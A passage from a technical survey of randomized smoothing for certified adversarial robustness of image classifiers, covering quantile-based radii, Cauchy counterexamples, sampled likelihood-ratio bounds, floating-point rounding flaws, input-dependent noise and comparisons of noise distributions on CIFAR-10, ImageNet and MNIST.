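*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends the method to measures of size such as ℓ1/2, which sums the square roots of the absolute changes and squares the result. A change of 1 in one pixel and a change of 0.01 in each of 100 pixels both have ℓ1 size 1, but their ℓ1/2 sizes are 1 and 100. To certify such measures, the method also draws the divider spacing at random for each entry. With a fixed spacing, the probability that a divider separates two values grows in proportion to their distance until it reaches 1. Averaging over many spacings turns this straight line into a concave curve.

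For any smooth, increasing, concave curve G on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at 0 and does not exceed 1, the distribution of spacings can be chosen so that two values a distance z apart are separated with probability G(z). The spacing w has density −w·G″(w) below 1, equals 1 with probability G′(1), and is infinite (no divider at all) with probability 1 − G(1). No class probability can then change by more than the sum of G(|δᵢ|) over the entries. A deterministic version needs at most 18,000 passes. On CIFAR-10 it reached 42.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ1/2 radius of 40, against 28.7% from converting the ℓ1 certificates. The method doesn't extend to ℓ2 because it requires a concave curve. Levine and Feizi leave deterministic ℓ2 certificates for ImageNet as an open problem.

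Ordinary ℓ1 certificates also don't account for the requirement that an attacked image be valid, with every entry between 0 and 1. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses this limit to derive significantly larger ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. The overlap formula shows why a gain is possible. For uniform noise with λ = 6 and p = 0.9, the standard radius is 4.8, which corresponds to changing one entry by 4.8. In a valid image no entry can change by more than 1, so the attacker must spread the change over several entries, which uncovers less of the cube for the same ℓ1 norm. Even the worst allowed shift then needs an ℓ1 norm of about 5.9 to change the prediction.

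### When the radius is a quantile

The ℓ1 radius 2λ(p − 1/2) is also the p-quantile of one entry of the uniform noise, and the Gaussian and Laplace ℓ1 radii are quantiles in the same way. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all three. Suppose the noise has independent entries that share a density q₁, which is even (the same at −z as at z) and log-concave. If F is the distribution function of one entry, then for p > 1/2 the tight ℓ1 radius is

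R = F⁻¹(p).

The theorem follows from the order in which the worst-case classifier takes in points. For a shift of r > 0 along the first axis, all the other entries cancel from the likelihood ratio. Writing q₁ as exp(−φ) up to a constant, with φ convex, gives

log L(z) = φ(z₁) − φ(z₁ − r).

This is the rise in φ from z₁ − r to z₁. Since φ is convex, its slope never decreases, so the rise never decreases as z₁ increases. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio. A density has this property for every r exactly when it is log-concave.

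The points with the lowest L are therefore those with the lowest z₁, and the half-space z₁ ≤ F⁻¹(p) is a worst case for every r, even if L is constant in places, as with Laplace noise. After the shift, the half-space has probability

β(p) = F(F⁻¹(p) − r).

Because the density is even, F(0) = 1/2, so β(p) exceeds 1/2 exactly when r < F⁻¹(p). Changing the entries one at a time, as for Laplace noise, extends the bound to shifts in every direction.

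Yang and colleagues use the maximal growth rate instead. For log-concave noise, the region of probability u that grows fastest is a half-space, and its growth rate is the one-dimensional density at its boundary. Dividing a small gain in probability by this density gives the distance that the boundary moves along the axis. Raising the probability from 1 − p to 1/2 therefore takes a shift equal to the distance from the p-quantile to the median at zero. A second version of their theorem covers densities with jumps, such as the uniform. This version assumes a convex density, which must be a slip for "log-concave", since no probability density on the whole line is convex.

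The theorem gives a certificate for many noises without any new calculation. Logistic noise with scale s has the quantile s log(p/(1 − p)), so its ℓ1 radius at p = 0.9 is 2.20s. Yang and colleagues also treat densities proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^k) for k ≥ 1. This family includes Laplace noise at k = 1 and Gaussian noise at k = 2, and approaches uniform noise as k grows. Standard software can compute its quantiles by inverting the gamma distribution. For k = 4, the radius at p = 0.9 is 0.78λ.

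The same argument works when the entries' densities have the same shape but different scales. If entry i has scale λᵢ, the argument certifies every shift δ for which the sum of |δᵢ|/λᵢ is below the quantile for scale 1.

### Cauchy noise, where the quantile is wrong

For noise that isn't log-concave, using the quantile as the radius can produce false certificates. One-dimensional Cauchy noise with scale 1 is a simple example. Its density is

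q(z) = 1/(π(1 + z²)),

which is even and has a single peak, and its p-quantile is tan(π(p − 1/2)). But its tails are heavy, and the likelihood ratio for a shift r > 0,

L(z) = (1 + z²)/(1 + (z − r)²),

is not monotone. Far out on either side, a point is almost as likely before the shift as after it, so L is close to 1. Moving from left to right, L dips below 1, rises to a peak just beyond r, and falls back towards 1. For any threshold above 1, the points where L exceeds it form an interval. If p is high enough for a certificate, the worst-case classifier returns another class only on such an interval and keeps the winning class on both sides, including the far right tail.

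#### Deriving the radius

The radius is the shift at which the other classes' interval reaches probability 1/2.

1. Let the interval have centre c and half-width h. The Cauchy distribution function is 1/2 + arctan(z)/π, so the clean probability of the interval is a difference of two arctangents divided by π. The subtraction formula for tangents gives tan(π × clean probability) = 2h/(1 + c² − h²).
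2. The same formula holds after the shift if one measures the centre from r, writing m = c − r in place of c. A probability of 1/2 makes the tangent infinite, so 1 + m² − h² = 0 and h = √(1 + m²).
3. Substituting c = r + m and this h into the first formula, with clean probability 1 − p, gives tan(π(1 − p)) = 2√(1 + m²)/(r(r + 2m)).
4. The worst-case interval is the one that needs the least clean probability to reach 1/2. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m = 2/r. The right-hand side is then 2/(r√(r² + 4)), which is equivalent to sin(π(1 − p)) = 2/(r² + 2).

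Solving for r gives the exact radius,

R = √(2(1/sin(π(1 − p)) − 1)).

At p = 0.9 this is about 2.11, while the quantile is 3.08. The worst-case interval, from 1.68 to 4.44, has clean probability 0.1, which a shift of 2.11 raises to 0.5. The half-line above 3.08 also has clean probability 0.1, but the same shift raises it to only 0.26, so considering only half-lines misses the worst case. A certificate based on the quantile would still cover a shift of 3, although the probability of the winning class could be as low as 0.33 there.

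The error grows quickly with p. As p approaches 1, the quantile grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), but the exact radius grows only in proportion to 1/√(1 − p).

| p | Growth-rate bound | Exact radius in one dimension | Quantile (not valid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.319 | 0.321 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.15 | 7.85 | 31.8 |

The growth-rate bound comes from the method of Yang and colleagues. They have a ready-made formula for densities that are log-convex on each side of zero, such as Pareto noise, but it doesn't apply here because the Cauchy density is log-concave between −1 and 1 and log-convex only beyond. The growth rate is still easy to find. As the noise begins to shift, the density rises at the relative rate 2z/(1 + z²), which is highest at z = 1. The region of probability u that grows fastest is an interval from some a < 1 to 1/a,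 and its growth rate is sin(πu)/π. Adding up the shift needed to grow from 1 − p to 1/2 gives a valid radius of

−log tan(π(1 − p)/2).

This is below the exact radius because the fastest-growing interval changes as the shift grows, so no single classifier is the worst case for every shift, whereas the half-space was for log-concave noise.

#### Several dimensions

The exact formula gives the radius only for noise in one dimension. With several independent Cauchy entries, it still describes a shift along one axis, but a shift in another direction can change the prediction with a smaller ℓ1 norm. Take p = 0.99 and two entries, where a shift along an axis has to reach 7.85 to change the prediction. Suppose the base classifier returns another class only when both entries of the noise lie between 2.18 and 8.58. Each entry does so with probability 0.1, so the other class has clean probability 0.01.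 A shift of 3.29 in both entries raises each of these probabilities to about 0.707 and their product to 0.5. The ℓ1 norm of that shift is 6.58, so a certificate of 7.85 would be false.

Under Cauchy noise, two distant values at once are much more surprising than one. The clean density falls as 1/r² at a point a distance r along one axis, but as 1/r⁴ at a point r/2 away in both coordinates. An attacker who needs a long shift can therefore make it more detectable, and so more damaging, by splitting it between two coordinates. Under Laplace noise, the density falls exponentially with the ℓ1 norm, so splitting a shift has no such advantage.

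The growth-rate bound holds in any number of dimensions, because only the axis directions need checking at each point along the shift. For two entries at p = 0.99, the true ℓ1 radius is therefore between 4.15 and 6.58.

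## Noise with no usable structure: estimating the likelihood ratio from samples

Some noise densities are easy to evaluate and sample, but there is no formula for the resulting distribution of L. One example is noise in which each entry is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 or 1.5, chosen by a separate coin toss. This mixture isn't log-concave, so its quantile isn't a safe radius. For a shift that changes many entries, L is a product of many factors and has no simple distribution.

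For a fixed shift δ, one can still sample L by drawing a noise vector z from q and computing q(z − δ)/q(z). Any unknown constant factor in q cancels. Sampling never calls the base classifier, so millions of draws are practical, and the same batch works for every model and image because the values depend only on the noise and the shift. Most of the computation goes into generating random numbers, about 15 trillion for 10⁸ draws at ImageNet size. If the noise entries are independent and δ changes only one, the densities of the others cancel and each draw needs only one random number.

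### How UniCR searches for the radius

Hong and colleagues automated this approach in UniCR, which accepts any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Estimate p from the votes in the usual way.
2. Choose a direction and a trial length for δ. Sample L under the clean noise and take its p-quantile as the threshold t.
3. Estimate the probability that L is at most t after the shift. This approximates β(p).
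4. Adjust the length by bisection until that probability is close to 1/2, where the guarantee ends in this direction.
5. Look for the direction in which this length is smallest, using particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far.

The swarm starts from shifts along one axis, or from shifts with all entries equal for the ℓ∞ norm. The whole computation takes less than ten seconds per image on average, even for ImageNet-sized images.

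The resulting radii, plotted against p, almost coincide with the exact formulas for Gaussian noise (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and Laplace noise (ℓ1). For Pareto noise they lie above the bound of Yang and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues therefore call loose. The agreement with the exact formulas tests the threshold and the bisection but hardly tests the search, because in all three cases the swarm starts in a worst-case direction. UniCR found no radius for Laplace noise against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts when p was low, although λ arcsin(2p − 1) is a valid ℓ2 radius for every p above 1/2.

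The confidence argument is also incomplete, because Hong and colleagues bound the error in the estimated distribution of L but don't subtract it from anything. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to show that, with about 400 samples, this error is almost certainly below 0.1. Allowing for an error of 0.1 in both the clean and the shifted probability would reduce the Gaussian radius from 1.28σ to 0.59σ at p = 0.9, and from 2.33σ to 0.97σ at p = 0.99.

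The UniCR paper argues that bisection approaches the right length in the limit, but it doesn't prove that the swarm finds the worst direction, noting only that symmetry in the noise can help. It concedes that UniCR "may not strictly satisfy certified robustness all the time". As further evidence, it reports that six attack methods, using perturbations exactly as large as the certified radius, changed no predictions on CIFAR-10 images. This is weak support because a real network is usually far from the worst case, so a radius that was somewhat too large would probably have passed the same test.

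### A lower bound that allows for sampling error

An estimate of β(p) can err in either direction, and one that is too high certifies too much. A sound procedure needs a lower bound, and the straight-line bound t·p − E[(t − L)₊] supplies one. Let h(z) again be the probability that a base classifier returns the winning class at x + z, and take any t ≥ 0. Then

Let q be the noise density, δ the perturbation, and h(z) ∈ [0, 1] the probability that the base classifier returns the certified class when the noise is z. Let L(z) = q(z − δ)/q(z) where q(z) > 0, and let p be a lower bound on ∫ h q dz. Then, for any t ≥ 0 and with the expectation taken over z ∼ q, ∫ h(z) q(z − δ) dz ≥ ∫ h L q dz = t ∫ h q dz − ∫ h (t − L) q dz ≥ t·p − E[(t − L)₊]. The first inequality drops any mass that the shifted noise places where q = 0, and the second uses 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and the bound p.

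The first step drops the points that only the shifted noise can reach. The last step holds because h has clean probability at least p and lies between 0 and 1. The bound holds for any t, so one can choose t using a first batch of draws and estimate the average from a fresh batch.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the average in this way and control its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of quantities with a known range. Since (t − L)₊ lies between 0 and t, the error with n draws and failure probability α is at most

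t √(log(1/α) / 2n).

(They use a two-sided version, with 2/α in place of 1/α.) Because of the factor t, the bound needs many draws when p is high. For Gaussian noise with p = 0.99 and a shift of length 2.33σ, at the edge of the exact radius, t is about 15. At confidence 0.999, the error is then about 0.09 with 10⁵ draws and 0.003 with 10⁸.

Subtracting this error turns t·p into t·(p − c), where c = √(log(1/α)/2n). With the best choice of t, the bound then equals β(p − c) on average, so sampling L weakens the bound as much as lowering the top-class probability by c would. With 10⁵ draws, c is about 0.006. This reduction hardly matters at p = 0.9 but is serious at p = 0.99993, where the other classes have a total probability of only 0.00007.

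Counting the draws that land in the region L ≤ t is more efficient than averaging, because t no longer multiplies the error. If the region has clean probability at most p, the worst-case classifier returns the winning class on all of it, so β(p) is at least the region's shifted probability. Each draw either lands in the region or doesn't, so Clopper–Pearson bounds apply. One sets t slightly below the estimated p-quantile, then confirms with fresh draws that the region's clean probability is at most p and its shifted probability is above 1/2. These are UniCR's second and third steps with the errors accounted for.

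The table gives Gaussian radii in units of σ, assuming a failure probability of 0.001 for the sampling of L and draws that match their expected values.

| p | Exact radius | Average, 10⁵ draws | Average, 10⁸ draws | Counts, 10⁵ draws | Counts, 10⁸ draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.32 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 2.52 | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.80 |

Counting fails when L has ties. For Laplace noise and a shift along an axis, every threshold below the maximum of L gives a region with shifted probability at most 1/2, and the maximum gives the whole space, so no threshold certifies anything, although the true radius is positive. The average works in this case without change. Counting works again if a coin toss decides which of the tied draws belong to the region.

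### Shifts that the search misses

A radius covers every shorter shift, but sampling checks only one shift at a time. Bisection assumes that a longer shift in the same direction does more damage. This is true for log-concave noise but not for the uniform noise with gaps described earlier, where bisection could return a length even though some shorter shifts change the prediction.

Missing the worst direction also overstates the radius. In the earlier example with two independent Cauchy entries, an equal shift in both entries could change the prediction at a smaller ℓ1 norm than any shift along an axis. UniCR starts its ℓ1 search on the axes, and Cauchy noise is one of the densities Hong and colleagues tested. A swarm would probably find the diagonal in two dimensions, but nobody has shown that it finds the worst direction in 3,072 dimensions.

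UniCR's search can therefore show that a published radius is too large, because a shift with β(p) below 1/2 refutes any certificate that covers it. Failing to find such a shift does not prove that the radius is valid, and the same caution applies to UniCR's conclusion about the Pareto bound.

For some noises, symmetry identifies the worst shift direction in advance. If the density depends only on the ℓ2 length of z, all ℓ2 shifts of the same size are equivalent, so checking one direction is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove two less obvious cases. For densities proportional to ‖z‖₁^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₁/b), the worst shift of a given ℓ1 size is along an axis. For densities proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/2σ²), the worst shift of a given ℓ∞ size is equal in every entry. Their sampled bounds are sound because they need only that worst shift.

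Noise whose entries are independent and share one density has another way out, if one accepts a smaller radius. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gave λ arcsin(2p − 1) for Laplace noise works whenever the density of one entry has finite Fisher information I, which is the average squared slope of its logarithm. The ℓ2 radius

arcsin(2p − 1) / √I

is then valid in every direction and any number of dimensions. For the coin-toss mixture, I is at most the average of 1/0.5² and 1/1.5², or 2.22, so at p = 0.9 the radius is at least 0.62. Not much is lost. When d is large, a shift spread evenly over all entries can change the prediction at a length of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√I. The best possible radius therefore exceeds the arcsine radius by at most 38% at p = 0.9, and by at most 70% at p = 0.99.

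A covering argument can certify the whole ball without assuming symmetry or independence. It uses a grid of shifts chosen so that every δ in the ball lies within ε of a grid point. Shifting the noise by a further ε changes the probability of any event by at most η, the total variation distance for a shift of that size. If β(p) exceeds 1/2 + η at every grid point, the whole ball is certified. For Gaussian noise in two dimensions with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.05σ, fewer than a thousand grid points certify a radius of 1.23σ, compared with the exact radius of 1.28σ, but the same spacing needs more than 10^4000 points for a CIFAR-10 image.

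So in high dimensions, a sound radius still requires a theorem about the noise that either identifies the worst direction or bounds the growth rate. No general method computes the tight radius for an arbitrary density.

### Rounding in floating-point arithmetic

The proofs assume real-valued noise, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the result when it adds noise to a pixel value. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can make a certificate badly wrong.

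Their example is a base classifier that takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the original number. With real numbers it always would, but in floating-point arithmetic the result depends on how the number was computed. With σ = 0.5, nearly all of 100,000 noisy copies of the input 210/255 pass the check, but only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0 do. The standard procedure with the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, although the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

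This happens because rounding limits x + ε to a set of values that depends on x. The noisy copies of x and x + δ therefore have fewer values in common than their densities imply. The difference is slight for a single number but compounds over all the entries of an image. Voráček and Hein estimate that one can change a typical CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 per entry so that a noisy copy of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the altered image. They also construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest vendor could use such a construction to pass a certification test on a known set of images.

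The repair treats rounding as part of the base classifier. Since the certificate assumes nothing about f, f can begin by rounding each noisy value to a multiple of 1/255. The program then draws the rounded value directly instead of adding real-valued noise, by comparing a random 64-bit integer with interval probabilities computed to high precision. On CIFAR-10, this took 9.87 seconds per image when all images shared one set of noise and 31.7 seconds when each image had fresh noise, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard method. Certified accuracy on 500 images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the unsound figures. In the example above, the corrected procedure certifies 0.6, which is safely below 0.82.

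The same fix works for any noise with independent entries whose interval probabilities we can compute, including the coin-toss mixture. It doesn't directly apply to noise with dependent entries.

Sampling L also introduces rounding error. For Gaussian noise at ImageNet size, the exponents in q(z) and q(z − δ) are both near 75,000, where single-precision numbers are 0.008 apart. Subtracting one exponent from the other can therefore put log L off by about 0.008, even if each exponent is as accurate as the format allows. Subtracting entry by entry and then summing the differences avoids most of this error.

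Rounding can also affect the last step, computing the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius of linear classifiers, for which an exact formula exists. They found them for more than half of their random classifiers when they also computed the size of the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting a small constant from the radius doesn't always fix this, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. They recommend using interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed lower and upper bounds through every operation, and reporting the lower bound on the radius.

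### Noise chosen separately for each input

A method that can certify any density can use a different one for each input, and UniCR chooses it by hill climbing. It starts from the noise used in training, adjusts the scale λ and exponent k of a density proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^k), and keeps each change that enlarges the radius. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report that certified accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.4% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and from 17.4% to 26.8% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 radius rose only from 0.95 to 0.98, and the average over the top fifth of radii fell from 2.43 to 2.36.

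On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, tuned noise gave 46.0% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.1, compared with 10.4% for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35. The Gaussian baseline is weak because this network does little better than guessing under that much noise.

A more serious problem is that the Neyman–Pearson argument compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If a program picks the noise after seeing x, the certificate applies to a classifier that uses x's noise everywhere in the ball. A deployed system that receives x + δ tunes the noise to x + δ instead, so it may return a different label. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may be inaccurate for inputs that an attacker has already altered, but reply that ordinary smoothing also depends on the input, through p. The comparison fails because fixed noise gives the same smoothed classifier for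 every input, even though p varies, so a certificate computed at an altered image is still true of that classifier.

Hill climbing tends to select noises whose estimated radius is high by luck, so the final certificate must be computed from new votes that were not used in the search.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), which shares UniCR's three authors, makes the condition explicit. Small networks compute a noise scale and a mean offset for each pixel from the clean image, and the theorem assumes the same noise for every perturbed version of that image. The paper reports gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. Its simpler variants use one noise pattern for all inputs, so they satisfy the condition automatically. The variant that adapts to each image satisfies it only in theory, because a system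 that receives an attacked image cannot determine what noise the clean one would have had.

An extreme choice of offset shows how much this allows. Let f be an undefended network and, for each class, store one image that f still recognises under heavy noise. For an input x, choose the offset that moves x onto the stored image of the class f(x). Nearly all votes then go to f(x), and the certificate is as large as the number of samples permits. But the deployed system repeats f's answer, so any attack that fools f also fools the system. The learned offsets are much milder, but the theorem would also apply to this extreme choice.

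Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, work out the worst case for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀ at x and a different standard deviation σ₁ at x + δ. The likelihood-ratio level sets are then spheres instead of planes, and the worst-case classifier separates the inside of a ball from the outside. In high dimensions the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost constant, close to σ√d, so even a slight change in σ is easy to detect. With p = 0.999, no shift, however short, can be certified for CIFAR-10 if σ₁ is below 0.953σ₀, or for ImageNet if σ₁ is below 0.994σ₀.

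They conclude that several earlier methods of choosing σ for each input have no valid guarantee. Their own method lets σ vary, but slowly enough that they can bound its change over the ball. On CIFAR-10 it certified more than constant noise when σ was 0.12 or 0.25, and generally less at 0.5. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) likewise notes that valid certificates require extra assumptions about how the noise depends on the input.

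The weakest useful assumption is that the noise stays constant inside the certified ball. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certify this instead of assuming it. A first smoothed classifier, with fixed noise, chooses σ from a short list and has a certified radius within which its choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses that σ to classify the image. The combined prediction is certified up to the smaller of the two radii. The two failure probabilities add up, so each stage gets half of α.

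This takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. It improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods that adapt the noise, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

The ordinary Neyman–Pearson argument works for any density, and it applies directly inside both radii because the noise there is the same at x and x + δ. Sun and colleagues instead prove the result through the Lipschitz property of Gaussian smoothing, and suggest that a Neyman–Pearson proof would be too restrictive. Since the argument isn't limited to Gaussian noise, the first stage could choose among noise shapes as well as noise levels. Tuning like UniCR's would then be sound for a finite list of densities, provided that each density has a valid radius of its own.

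## How the noises compare at equal variance

At the same p, doubling the scale of any noise doubles its certified radius, so a comparison between noises has to fix the scale first, usually by giving every entry variance 1. Gaussian noise then has σ = 1. Laplace noise has variance 2λ², so λ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Uniform noise has variance λ²/3, so λ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The ℓ1 radii are then Φ⁻¹(p) for Gaussian noise, −0.71 log(2(1 − p)) for Laplace noise and 3.46(p − 1/2) for uniform noise.

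| p | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise has the largest radius up to p ≈ 0.933, Gaussian noise has the largest from there to p ≈ 0.954, and Laplace noise has the largest above that.

The order changes because of the tails. Variance is the average squared distance from zero, so a noise that sometimes takes very large values must stay close to zero the rest of the time. About 1.4% of Laplace entries lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% of Gaussian entries and none of the uniform entries. At variance 1, the density at zero is 0.71 for the Laplace, 0.40 for the Gaussian and 0.29 for the uniform.

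Each of these radii is the p-quantile of one noise entry, so its growth rate in p is 1 divided by the density at that quantile. Near p = 1/2 the quantile is close to zero, where the Laplace density is the highest of the three, so the Laplace radius grows slowest. At high p the quantile is in the tail, and the Laplace radius grows fastest. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.991 adds 0.075 to the Laplace radius, 0.039 to the Gaussian radius and 0.003 to the uniform radius.

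To certify an ℓ1 radius of 1, the base classifier must return the winning class on at least 79% of noisy copies under uniform noise, 84% under Gaussian noise and 88% under Laplace noise. For a radius of 2, the requirement is slightly lower under Laplace noise (97.0%) than under Gaussian noise (97.7%), and uniform noise cannot certify that radius.

Matching the average variance at 1 does not make a comparison fair if the entries have different scales. In the later paper on asymmetric noise, Hong and colleagues show that the certified radius in this case is the usual radius times the smallest scale. If half the entries had standard deviation 0.5 and the other half 1.32, the average variance would still be 1, but the radius at a given p would be half as large as if every entry had standard deviation 1. Any gain in radius from uneven noise must therefore come from a higher p.

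### The most that sampling can certify

The last row of the table requires a p of 0.999, and the number of samples limits how large p can be. If every noisy copy gets the same class and the failure probability is 0.001, the largest possible ℓ1 radii at variance 1 are as follows.

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
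| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 4.66 | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 6.28 | 1.73 |

With 100 samples, the choice of noise hardly matters, though Laplace noise does slightly worse than the other two. Its advantage at high p appears only with enough samples to prove that p is high.

A larger noise scale raises the ceiling on the certified radius for every noise. With 100,000 samples, certifying an ℓ1 radius of 4 requires a standard deviation above 0.64 for Laplace noise, 1.05 for Gaussian noise and 2.31 for uniform noise. Whether the extra noise is practical depends on how well a network classifies the noisy images. Equal variance can be a poor proxy for equal classification difficulty, as results from trained networks show.

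### Uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise at each level, adding the same kind of noise in training as in certification. They used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They certified with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001. For each noise and radius, they report the best certified accuracy over all noise levels.

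| ℓ1 radius | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 61% | 55% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 39% | 49% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 24% | 46% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 43% | 16% | 42% | 26% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| 3.0 | 27% | 7% | 33% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 22% | 4% | 28% | 17% |

Uniform noise beat Laplace noise at every radius, and it also beat Gaussian noise. The comparison at large radii is not quite even, though, because every noise was trained at standard deviations up to 1.5, but only uniform noise and others with cube-shaped densities were also trained at levels up to 3.5. Uniform noise with standard deviation 1.5 cannot certify a radius above 2.6, so its results in the last two rows come from levels at which nobody trained a Laplace model.

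Levine and Feizi's replication came within 1.5 percentage points of the original uniform results. With ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10, its best uniform models had standard deviation 0.5 at radius 0.5, 1.0 at radius 1.0, and at least 1.75 from radius 1.5 upward. The wider range of standard deviations therefore explains none of the 20-point lead at radius 1.0, but it might explain some of the lead at larger radii.

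#### Why cubes suit ℓ1 attacks

Yang and colleagues had predicted from theory that uniform noise would do well. They consider the region where a noise density exceeds a given level. For a given volume, the maximal growth rate at p = 1/2 is lowest when this region is a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimizes a crystal's surface energy. This shape is a cube for ℓ1 perturbations and a ball for ℓ2 perturbations. Their theorem covers only inputs with p just above 1/2, but the experiments suggest that the conclusion extends further.

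Other densities that are constant on the surfaces of cubes matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10 after tuning but did not outperform it. One example is noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose entries are not independent. Its tail matters little here. At variance 1 and CIFAR-10 size, its certified ℓ1 radius is almost exactly 3.46(p − 1/2), the same as for uniform noise. The radius has no upper limit in principle, but it grows faster than this formula only when 1 − p is below 1/(2d), or 0.00016. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius exceeds the formula by less than 0.001.

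For ℓ2 perturbations, noises with ball-shaped level sets performed about as well as the Gaussian but did not surpass it. Yang and colleagues found that a spike at the origin only reduced the certified radius, although Zhang and colleagues had argued for noise more concentrated around zero.

### How much of the gain came from easier training

A higher certified accuracy can come from a larger radius at the same p or from a network that reaches a higher p. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with weaker networks.

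With a fully connected network, accuracy at radius 0 was identical for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise of the same variance, in both training and testing. Uniform noise still gave the highest certified accuracy, though by a smaller margin than before, and this part of the gain must come from the radius formula. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, uniform noise also gave much higher accuracy at radius 0, and the gap was even larger with the Wide ResNet. The researchers conclude that easier training explains more of the improvement than the larger radius does.

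The radius formula still contributes to certified accuracy with strong networks. Among Wide ResNets with the same training accuracy, those with uniform noise had clearly higher certified accuracy at radius 0.25, except where training accuracy was close to 100%. This matches the table of radii, in which uniform noise loses its advantage as p approaches 1.

They then used a fixed rotation of the input space to find out why uniform noise is easier to learn from. The usual certificates no longer necessarily hold after such a rotation, so they compared only accuracy at radius 0:

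- **Rotated images, ordinary noise.** The advantage of uniform noise shrank but did not disappear.
- **Ordinary images, rotated noise.** The advantage disappeared.

They interpret this as a sign that uniform noise happens to suit convolutional networks and natural images. The second result also has a simpler explanation. A rotation that mixes many entries turns each one into a weighted sum of thousands of independent values, and such sums are nearly Gaussian whatever the original noise was, so the network receives almost the same noise in all three cases. The test therefore shows that the advantage depends on the shape of the noise in individual pixels, but it is weaker evidence about the role of convolution.

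Part of the reason may be that uniform noise hides a flat patch of an image less well. Suppose 100 neighbouring pixels have the same brightness and the noise has variance 1. Under Gaussian noise, the best estimate of that brightness is the average of the noisy values, with a typical error of 0.10. Under uniform noise, the midpoint between the lowest and highest values has a typical error of 0.024, because every noisy value sets a hard limit on the original. The same property makes uniform noise weak against ℓ∞ attacks. A convolutional network that looks at small patches could learn to use it. By the same argument, Laplace noise should have a smaller advantage over Gaussian noise, since the median of the patch has an error of about 0.07 under Laplace noise.

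### A search on MNIST with a different winner

In UniCR, Hong and colleagues also searched for the best noise for a whole dataset. They took densities proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β), with α chosen to fix the variance, and tried 14 values of β from 0.25 to 5 on MNIST. For each exponent, they trained a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) and certified 1,000 test images with 1,000 samples each. The robustness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the highest accuracy among four standard deviations (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) at each radius.

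The best exponent was 0.75 for ℓ1 and 2.25 for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The paper concludes that Laplace noise is not optimal against ℓ1 perturbations and that Gaussian noise is not optimal against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations.

The table compares their scores with two calculations. The first is an upper bound on the ℓ1 score: the radius certified when all 1,000 samples vote for the same class, at standard deviation 1 and failure probability 0.001. The second is a prediction of the ℓ2 score from the Gaussian one. If every noise reaches the same p and the worst shift is spread evenly over the pixels, the radius is proportional to 1/√I, where I is the Fisher information of one entry.

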